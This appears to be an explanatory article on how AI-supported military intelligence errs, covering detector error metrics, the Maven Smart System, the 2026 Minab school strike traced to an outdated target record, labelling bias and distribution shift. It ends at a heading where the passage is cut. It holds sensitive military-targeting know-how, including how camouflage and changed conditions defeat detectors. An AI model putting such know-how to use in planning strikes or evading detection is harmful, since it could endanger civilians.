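# How AI-supported military intelligence goes wrong: model errors, data leakage and false alarms in threat forecasting

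## What machine learning does in military intelligence, and what counts as an error

Military intelligence is the work of collecting information about foreign forces and places, judging what it means, and getting that judgement to someone who can act on it. Decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend targets or actions while a person formally decides, go back to the 1970s, when engineers wrote their rules by hand as decision trees. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts how developers now mostly build such systems with machine learning, in which a program fits patterns to a great many examples. Machine learning can process more imagery and text than any staff could read, but when it goes wrong there is seldom a single faulty rule for an engineer to find.

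### From the sensor to the commander

US doctrine divides intelligence work into six steps, which Joint Staff J7's *Intelligence Operations* (2019) sets out for headquarters staffs. Suppose a commander wants to know whether a missile brigade is about to leave its garrison. In planning and direction, the staff makes the question a priority requirement, because there are never enough satellites and drones for every question. In collection, a satellite photographs the garrison and an antenna picks up radio traffic. Processing and exploitation turn this material into something usable, such as a labelled image or a translated transcript. In analysis and production, analysts combine it with what the databases already hold (where the brigade's depots are, what each building is for, how long the unit needs to load) and write a judgement. Dissemination brings the judgement to the commander. In evaluation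 and feedback, users report whether the intelligence answered the question. Joint Staff J7 describes this last step as "often the least observed", although it is where errors would come to light.

Intelligence work can use machine learning at nearly every step, and the output of one step is the input of the next. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that corrupt or outdated data can feed straight into a decision to use force even when a person remains formally in control, because the software has framed the choice before that person sees it.

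### Indications and warning

The branch of intelligence that watches for signs of a coming attack and decides when to raise an alarm is traditionally called indications and warning. *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Grabo, an analyst who had spent 30 years on the subject at the US Department of Defense, traces the craft to the crises of the late 1940s, above all the Berlin blockade. Analysts began to list things a country might do before going to war, such as mobilising reserves, moving units out of their home stations, requisitioning transport and imposing unusual secrecy. Each item on the list was an indicator, and evidence that it was actually happening was an indication, which might or might not mean war. The 2013 revision of *Joint Publication 2-0*, the American doctrine on intelligence, shortened the name to "warning", though the older term is still in use.

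Grabo distinguishes tactical warning, which comes when the attack is under way or too close to call back, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to act. For either kind to count, the analyst must convey it to the decision-maker, who must believe it. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found the same requirements throughout the later literature, which treats a warning as a communication that must be timely and persuasive. A warning that comes too early also does harm, because people who have heard several stop listening.

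Grabo held that most intelligence failures came from misjudging material already in hand, and that in a live crisis the volume of reports could overwhelm the people reading them. Software that sorts reports therefore addresses a real cause of failure. But it can also worsen another hazard Grabo listed, false confirmation, in which reports that look independent share one origin. Suppose a detector marks a vehicle, a second program raises the site's rank because of the mark, and a third writes a summary citing both. A tired analyst may then count three pieces of evidence where there is one.

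### Four kinds of system

A *detector* takes an image, a video frame or a radar picture and outputs boxes around objects, each with a label ("tank", "launcher") and a score. A *scorer* takes a record about a person or place and outputs a number that staff use to rank that person or place against others. A *forecaster* takes past events and current indicators and outputs the probability of a defined event, such as a 12% chance of an attack across a certain border within 30 days. A *language model* takes text (intercepts, reports or an analyst's question) and outputs more text, such as a summary or a recommended course of action.

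Wood and colleagues object that arguments about "military AI" group different systems together and blame one for another's faults. Errors, for example, differ by system. Anyone with a better photograph can check whether a detector was right to report a tank in a field. It is much harder to check whether a scoring system was right to rate a man as a threat, because somebody first had to decide what "threat" means and which past cases count as examples. Analysts can test forecasts that give a 12% chance of attack only by checking whether attacks follow about 12% of a large number of them, so a single attack does not prove such a forecast wrong. A language model summarizing a report can write a true sentence and still make an error by leaving out the report's "possibly".

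In practice, these kinds are mixed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. A wrong entry could come from any of several models, and an analyst could not tell which from the ranking alone.

### The Maven Smart System

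The best-known system of this mixed kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and the data-analysis company Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), it now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it receives more than 179 data feeds.

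*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers use the software. It runs detectors on incoming imagery and highlights pictures for analysts, who review them and pick out possible targets. The system then sends the request up the chain of command for approval, passes an approved target to a unit that can fire on it, and stores the damage assessment afterwards. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

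Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a period that included the war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. An agreement of October 1 opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. This consolidation eliminates much of the copying between programs, but it also means that one wrong record can reach far more people than before.

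### Counting errors

Suppose a team tests a detector on 1,000 satellite image tiles and knows from other evidence that 100 of them show a missile launcher. The detector's result for each tile falls into one of four categories.

| | Launcher present | No launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector raises an alarm** | 90 (true alarms) | 45 (false alarms) |
| **Detector stays silent** | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct silences) |
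| **Total** | 100 | 900 |

The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The *miss rate* is the share of real threats that it fails to flag (10 of 100, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real threats (90 of 135, or about 67%).

Much confusion comes from the denominators. A vendor can truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 5% while an analyst using the same detector finds that one alarm in three is false, because the vendor divides the false alarms by the number of empty tiles and the analyst divides them by the number of alarms. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common launchers are among the tiles, and it falls as launchers become rarer even if the detector doesn't change. Overall accuracy is less useful than any of the other three measures. Here it is 94.5%, but a detector that never raised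 an alarm would score 90%.

These counts apply at one *threshold*, the score above which the system or its user raises an alarm. If the team raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the detector might flag 70 of the launchers and only 9 of the empty tiles. The false alarm rate then drops to 1% and precision rises to 89%, but the miss rate triples to 30%. The same model now makes fewer false alarms and more misses, so a buyer can learn very little from an error rate without knowing the threshold. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does, and one that suits a unit choosing what to bomb is unlikely to suit a unit listening for the first sign of an invasion.

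*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a detector gives 200 objects a score of 0.9 and 180 of them are launchers, it is well calibrated at that score. If only 120 are, it is overconfident, though it may still rank likely launchers above unlikely ones. Overconfidence can mislead a commander, who will naturally take "90%" on a screen as a probability. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, call the confidence estimates of such classifiers "often dubious" because they can attach high confidence to a wrong answer, and add that operators generally have no tool that warns them when an output is likely to be wrong. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for warning, for example if it gives 1% every morning when attacks come on 1% of days.

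The table compares the detector's output only with what the testers believe to be true, and only on the question they chose to test. A detector can find a building correctly while the database entry for the building's use is years out of date, and the table will still record a success. The strike on Minab, in Iran, raised the question of such outdated entries. Warnings are harder still to score. If an alarm leads a country to mobilise and the attacker then decides not to attack, the alarm looks false, and Grabo observed that one can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. An alarm that comes an hour before the attack looks true but may be worthless. Anyone who wants to score a warning system has to decide beforehand which event counts, where, within what period and with how much notice, and some alarms will still be hard to classify.

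### Two meanings of "data leakage"

Practitioners use "data leakage" for two largely unrelated problems. *Evaluation leakage* occurs when information about the answers reaches a model before the test. If pictures of the same launcher, taken on the same afternoon, are in both the training set and the test set, a detector can score well because it has effectively been trained on the test scene, and its measured error rates will be lower than its error rates in the field. *Data exposure* occurs when training or operational data reaches people who should not have it. An adversary who obtained labelled images would learn which sites had been photographed and what the analysts had recognised there.

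Evaluation leakage and exposure can each occur without the other. A securely stored test set can still overlap with the training data, and a public benchmark can keep the two strictly separate. Different people also handle the two problems. Testers deal with evaluation leakage through the way they divide the data, while an organisation deals with exposure by controlling access and choosing its computers carefully. Probasco notes that Maven restricts what each user sees by role and clearance. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper said the department cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres.

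### The case for these systems

People also make targeting errors without machine learning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, both of which happened despite large staffs and elaborate procedures. They also describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. A shared, current database removes some of those errors. Working faster can also improve accuracy if staff spend the saved hours on checking.

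The most quoted evidence comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American formation that specialises in rapid deployment. It developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The first experiment, in 2020, did not go especially well, and the corps's deputy commander gave the system a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. But the corps worked in 90-day cycles with the developers on hand, so when soldiers noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm, they could get it improved quickly.

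A hundredfold saving in staff is remarkable, even allowing for the 21 or more companies whose engineers supplied the software, but it is a result about labour and tempo. Probasco's evidence comes from interviews and the observation of a development exercise, and the comparison is between a cell in exercises and a cell at war. When Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco restate the result in 2026, they say that 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000, without mentioning the exercises. Neither version gives the share of nominated targets that the cell had identified correctly, or the share of real targets that it missed.

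The wartime figures also lack an error rate. Officials credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day, but that count doesn't show how many strikes hit the right target. Manson gives higher figures for capacity, about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 after. If 2% of targets were wrong at both speeds, the number of wrong targets would rise from 20 to 100 a day, and Manson reports that the chance to cross-check has been shrinking as the pace rises. None of this shows that Maven is less accurate than the staffs it replaced, since the 2003 cell's error rate is also missing.

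## Keeping the underlying records current

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. According to journalists who reconstructed the strike, the school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military, on land that the base had once included. The American target database still listed the building as one of the Guard's naval facilities. If the Guard's navy is a priority, software that works correctly will still recommend the school as a target, because the record it uses is out of date.

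### From the wall to the strike

Commercial satellite images showed the site in Minab changing over several years. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes images from 2013 that show the school and the base as one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls were finished by 2017 at the latest. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

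Some American analysts noticed the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), one of them wrote a remark about them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, and nobody passed the remark on to commanders. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years without correcting the database entry. Before the war, staff fed the entry into the Maven Smart System with the other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

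| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and entrances separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Soccer pitch and play markings are visible | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst remarks on the changes in an unconnected tool | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
| After 2019 | Further reviews leave the entry as it was | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry |
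| Before the war | Staff feed the old entry into Maven, and the site becomes a recommended target | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school and its grounds | Destruction at the site; unnamed officials for American responsibility |

The last row has some independent support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites eight munitions experts who studied footage of a strike on a building near the school, and notes that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The evidence for the middle of the chain, where the error could have been caught, comes entirely from anonymous sources.

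The building's classification seems to have been older than the images of it. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. But Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Both figures can be right if someone classified the building long ago and newer images were later added to its file without anyone reconsidering the classification.

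Which entry was wrong is also not quite settled. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported preliminary findings that the strike was meant for a Guard facility near the school. In later accounts, the school site itself was labeled as the Guard's. The base's outline may still have included the school, or a single building may have been mislabeled. These errors would need different corrections, and only the full inquiry could show which one occurred.

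### MIDB and MARS

The target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It dates from the 1980s and describes installations, forces and population centres around the world. It also holds the national lists of targets and of places that American forces must not strike. The database that listed a school at Minab as a target is therefore the same one that protects schools when analysts record them correctly.

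*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) could no longer meet the demand for information. It lacked the capacity to store everything that forces needed, it could not use machine learning, and people had to update its records largely by hand. MIDB also fed hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, so an outdated entry could appear in many of them at once. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) planned no significant upgrade because it was already building a replacement.

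The audit also describes a division of labour that helps explain how a remark could be lost. "Contributors", such as the agency that handles satellite imagery, supply source material, while "producers", such as the intelligence centres of the armed services, write the authoritative records. If a contributor notices a playground, the record in MIDB doesn't change until a producer acts on it. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that at least two of the systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no connection to the target database.

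Outdated records were a known problem well before Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the same reporters that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Staff who start this work when a war looks likely will probably not finish in time.

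MIDB's replacement is the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which DIA began developing in 2018. It is supposed to take in data automatically, detect anomalies and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. Each of those functions might have helped at Minab. The pandemic kept GAO's auditors from the classified data they needed to examine the program's cost and schedule. GAO's only recommendation was a better plan for consulting the system's users. DIA issued such a plan in June 2021 and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but MIDB itself did not change.

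Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* quotes the program's chief as expecting MARS to be fully operational in early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB. But a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, two months after the strike, still describes both systems as in use and MIDB as the authority for targeting data.

Outdated records can also cause false alarms and missed warnings. MIDB records the order of battle (which units an army has and where they are) only as a static snapshot. Suppose a brigade moved two years ago, in peacetime, to a new garrison near a border, and nobody updated its entry. A program that compares fresh imagery with the database will find the brigade far from its recorded home station and count this as an indication of attack. The alarm is false even though the detector found real vehicles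 and the comparison was sound. If the database instead wrongly places the brigade at the border already, the program will not flag its actual arrival there.

### The alerts that commanders overrode

CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some of the Iranian records as outdated and due for review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Three unnamed sources described the decision, and two said the motive was "expediency" in the rush to assemble targets, according to Straight Arrow News. Analysts had been updating the records before the attack but did not finish. According to Aydogan's summary, they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified.

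That order of work is easy to defend, because a missile launcher can be gone in an hour, whereas a building stays at its coordinates. But the building's use can change, and checking only its position won't reveal that.

In the Los Angeles Times's later account, officials said that some personnel at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why those personnel expected this. So another system was issuing alerts about old records while some Maven users may have taken a lack of warnings there to mean that the records were good. The published accounts do not establish whether the alerts ever appeared in Maven. Engineers need to build the missing connection if they did not, but a better connection would not have helped if people saw the alerts in Maven and went ahead.

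### The dispute over cause

The officials involved in the inquiry say that small failures accumulated, starting with old intelligence. They also blame the pace of the attack. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken staff hours. The officials say that some at Centcom relied too much on the software, a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

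Another complaint is that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon teams that mapped the civilians around a target and suggested less dangerous ways to strike it. He reduced them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and the officials do not know whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

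A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for looking for gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for what goes into Maven, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contracts do not promise.

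In the weeks after the strike, former military officials went further and blamed the people who maintain target lists, saying that AI would have been unlikely to make the error (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Software can compare old and new images, and an ordinary internet search would have found the school, which was in Iranian business listings. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also calls the strike a human error caused by faulty historical data, but says AI-enabled tools almost certainly handled the target at some stage.

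These positions conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left the wrong label in MIDB, and no account describes a detector misreading the school or a language model inventing a naval base. This supports Palantir and the former officers on where the error began. But a database error does harm only if every later check misses it, and the inquiry's officials say that some of the people who should have checked were relying on Maven. The claim that AI would have caught the error is plausible but untested. Albergotti's sources describe what image comparison can do but cite no trial of it on sites like this one.

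The doctrine allows a commander to order "target vetting", a human check on the intelligence in which officials look at new imagery and at disagreements over what a target is. Vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it before the first day of a campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that Centcom reviewed its targets before the war but that it remains unclear whether Centcom used this procedure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for it.

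The inquiry's report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, and no later release has come to light. Centcom's commander ordered the investigation in March and chose an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The findings went to Centcom in April and stayed there. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported in July that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth DIA analysis either. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to supersede that analysis, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. The evidence for the 2019 remark, the overridden alerts and the reliance on Maven therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to prefer one culprit to another. In a finding published under their own name, United Nations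 investigators concluded in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and they judged this to be worse than negligence.

### Checks on the records

The remedies are mostly ordinary database practice. The first is to give every record a source and several dates. A single "last reviewed" date would be dangerous. At Minab, analysts looked at the building repeatedly, so the entry could have appeared current even though its label was more than ten years old. A useful record states when the newest image was taken, when somebody last judged what the site is for, what evidence supported that judgement, and which office made it.

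The next step is to give each label an expiry date, and a staff can calculate how much work that would take. If 1% of 5,000 fixed sites change their use each year and analysts recheck every site once in ten years, they do two checks per working day, and about 240 labels are wrong at any time. With a two-year cycle, they do ten checks a day and about 50 labels are wrong. Both error figures assume that the checks are spread evenly and that each one catches any change, which the reviews at Minab did not do. An office could shorten the cycle for sites in towns and lengthen it for a radar station in the desert.

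Someone also has to decide what happens when a record expires. Alerts were evidently not enough in February. A stricter system would take an expired target off the list until a named officer either confirms it from recent evidence or signs to accept the risk of proceeding without that confirmation. If the Pentagon had introduced such a rule just before the war, it might have blocked much of the opening attack, and commanders would have been under great pressure to switch it off. The rule can work only if target records are kept under review in peacetime.

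Linking the databases would have been the most direct way to deal with the 2019 remark. Every system needs to use the same identifier for each site, so that a comment in an imagery tool appears on the target record as an open question that someone has to answer. Maven users should also be able to see alerts in MIDB. The revised doctrine calls for shared data like this instead of local databases, but states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged".

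Software can start by comparing target records with public maps. If a map shows a school at a target's coordinates, the software can send the record to a person for review. The absence of a school from the map proves very little, so passing this check should never count as confirmation of a target.

Comparing images is more powerful, but the choice of images matters. According to Albergotti, reviewers check each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send it for pixel-by-pixel comparison if they notice something odd. The software therefore examines only targets that a person already doubts. Running it on every target would remove that dependence. It would also have to compare the newest image with the one on which the label was based. At Minab, comparing a 2026 image with one from 2019 might have shown little change, since the walls and the playground were in both, but comparing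 it with one from 2013 would have clearly shown the new wall.

When two entries conflict, choosing the newest, the official or the most common one can preserve an error. If a clerk saves an old label again, it becomes newer than a correct remark entered earlier. Trusting the official database would have upheld the naval base label. A majority vote is no better, because hundreds of systems draw on MIDB and will repeat its mistakes, which is the false confirmation Grabo warned of. For targets, a safer rule is that any dated sign of civilian use suspends the entry until an analyst resolves the conflict in writing. This rule will suspend some real military sites, and an adversary could exploit it by painting a playground on a barracks roof. In warning work, ignoring a true report may be the worse error, so it makes more sense to show analysts both entries with their dates.

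Palantir has since added checks of this sort to Maven. According to one unnamed person familiar with the matter, the new functions recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Palantir now sells this function, although its spokesperson described it as no part of the company's responsibility. The same person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, how many targets the software had checked or how many of the anomalies were real errors. There is also no report of the checks being tested on the old Minab entry, which would be an obvious first test.

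## Labelling and testing a detector

The error at Minab began with one wrong label in a database. A detector depends on thousands of labels, which people attach to images before training starts. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, a single algorithm needs about 10,000 accurately labelled images. The Pentagon had no such collection when Maven began, and Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) describes how thousands of people labelled images by hand.

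### How a detector learns from labels

An annotator draws a box around each launcher in an image and types its name, and everything outside the boxes counts as background. The detector is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. At first its output is close to random. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the score for each region with the annotator's label, and shifts the numbers slightly so that the same image would produce a closer match next time. The program repeats this for the whole collection many times.

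The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. If the network gives "launcher" a probability of 0.9 and the annotator marked the launcher, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the annotator overlooked it, the labelled answer is "background", which the network gave only 0.1. The penalty is then −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and the program makes a large correction that moves the network away from the right answer.

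A few random labelling errors do little harm because the correct labels outweigh them. But annotators tend to overlook the same kinds of launcher, such as those in shade or under netting. If they overlook 60% of the launchers under netting, the detector minimises its training penalty by giving such launchers a score of 0.4. With a detection threshold of 0.5, it will then miss all of them.

Bad labels also distort test results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test tiles show a launcher, but the annotators overlooked 28 of them, so the test labels include only 72. A detector that finds exactly those 72 gets a perfect score, although its true miss rate is 28%. If a better detector finds all 100, the testers will count 28 of its correct detections as false alarms.

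### Rare targets and the people who label them

People who search for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. When almost every picture is empty, people answer "no" more readily, so they miss more of the targets that do appear and raise fewer false alarms.

The usual remedy for careless labelling is to ask several people and take the majority answer, which works only if their errors are largely independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into "blasts", which are cancerous, and other cells. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students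 missed even more. If three voters are each independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right 78% of the time when each voter is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

The researchers then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They used the same kind of blood-cell image, and 290 people took part. Labellers received no feedback on two thirds of the images in a contest. The rest had known answers, which the app revealed after each response and used to rank the contestants. Blasts always made up 20% of the cells in the images without feedback. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and the form of the answer (a yes or no, or a probability on a slider).

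For each feedback share they produced four sets of labels, combining nine people's answers per image:

- the proportion of "yes" votes
- the average of the stated probabilities
- the same average after a statistical correction of each person's probabilities
- that corrected average after a second correction, applied to the crowd's result.

They trained neural networks on each of the eight sets and tested them against the true answers.

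With 20% blasts in the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts, and the crowd's yes-or-no votes missed 28%. Networks trained on those votes missed 24%, slightly fewer than the votes themselves. Feedback with 50% blasts lowered the miss rate in every variant but caused more false alarms. Stated probabilities also helped the crowd when blasts were rare, since averaging them takes account of an uncertain "perhaps" that a yes-or-no vote discards.

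Correcting each labeller separately backfired in the 20% condition, where the individual miss rate rose to 58%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few images with known answers for a stable correction. Correcting the crowd's average worked much better. The formula, in which *p* is the crowd's probability and *f* the corrected one, is

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

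The researchers chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. Before this step, about three quarters of the images that the crowd had rated 29% to 43% likely to show a blast did show one. With α = 1 and β = 1.7 (values chosen here for illustration), a doubtful crowd estimate of 36% becomes 75%, while a confident rejection at 5% rises only to 22%, still below 50%. In the experiment, the correction cut the crowd's miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

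Networks trained on these corrected labels missed the fewest blasts of any in the 20% condition, and their scores were much closer to the true frequencies. This closeness was measured by expected calibration error, which groups cases by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its share of real blasts, weighted by group size. In all eight variants, the networks were less well calibrated than their training labels, so someone has to check the scores again after training.

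These percentages come from images of blood cells and should not be applied to launchers. The cells are not deliberately hidden, each image requires only a yes-or-no answer, and a target that appears in one image out of five is common by the standards of satellite surveillance. But the prevalence effect has appeared in enough kinds of visual search that a labelling office should expect it. It could mix known launchers into the stream, ask labellers for probabilities and correct the pooled answers. Epping and colleagues add that it should keep a separate set with a realistic share of targets for measuring performance.

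The harder part for an armed force is getting labelled images at all and keeping the labels current. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) explains that labels have to keep up with new variants and camouflage, but classification rules routinely keep the necessary images from developers. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles American satellite imagery. Labels for targeting also have to be more specific. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90.

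### Maven in sand, jungle and snow

Even perfect labels describe only the scenes in the training pictures. The conditions in which a model is used may differ from those it was trained on, a difference called distribution shift. A network learns whatever separates tanks from background in its examples, which may include the colour of sand or the hard edge of a desert shadow, and those clues are missing in a snowfield.

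The best-known figures for Maven date from early 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's figure could fall as low as 30% when there was snow or cloud in the image or when it was searching for a new type of object. Later accounts have simplified this. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives 60% in good weather and 30% in snow, and Military Times applies the numbers to objects in general. None of these accounts gives the number of images, the threshold or the false alarm rate. They also omit how well the soldiers did in snow, so readers can't tell whether the gap between people and software widens in bad weather or both just get worse.

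*Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

The earliest figures seem to contradict each other, but both could be true of one detector. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% a week into the first combat trials, in late 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may describe different places and versions. But if a detector finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a video and also boxes 100 rocks and clouds, it has found 80% of the vehicles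 and 56% of its detections are wrong.

Retraining can correct many of a detector's errors. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the models in use in February 2022 were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading to Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find equipment. But according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, there would be 4,000 in an area 20 kilometres on each side.

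Manson told Bateman that target recognition aboard American drones had not been successful either. The developers retrained algorithms built for satellite imagery on pictures of Chinese ships, and the retrained versions could sometimes recognise a destroyer. Manson blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so this is weaker evidence of distribution shift than the Philippine case.

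Software can also beat people on the same footage. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the video, it detected the man in less than a second. Kraus mentions a raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. These are single incidents, and people tend to remember successes, but they are a reason not to take "84% against 60%" to mean that people are generally better than machines.

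The 2024 figures are old, and today's detectors are very probably better, given how fast computer vision has moved. How much better is unclear, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure and is mostly about the platform as a whole. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy" for the detectors. Pierson goes further, calling the technology mature and institutions the real obstacle, and argues that newer models trained on broad collections of images need far fewer hand-made labels. Pierson's case is strongest for detecting change and tracking ships or vehicles over time. For fine-grained targeting, Pierson warns that models trained on fixed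 datasets can quickly become obsolete.

### Camouflage

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He expects it to do better against a massive offensive in the open, and his company leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. Matviyuk sells such systems and would gain from a higher number, which lends his estimate some credibility. But it is one developer's judgement about drones at the front, with no test behind it that others could examine, and it doesn't measure the same thing as Maven's percentages.

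Camouflage differs from snow in that an opponent chooses it. A team can collect winter images in advance, but a tank crew that notices which vehicles get hit will change its netting. (Decoys and spoofed signals work the other way round, by making a detector report things that aren't there.)

An annotator cannot draw a box around a tank he cannot see, so the best-hidden tanks are missing from both the training and test labels. The measured miss rate therefore covers only tanks that a person could find. To include the hidden ones, an army can hide its own vehicles at recorded positions, photograph the area from the air and label the images from the position log.

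### Confidently wrong

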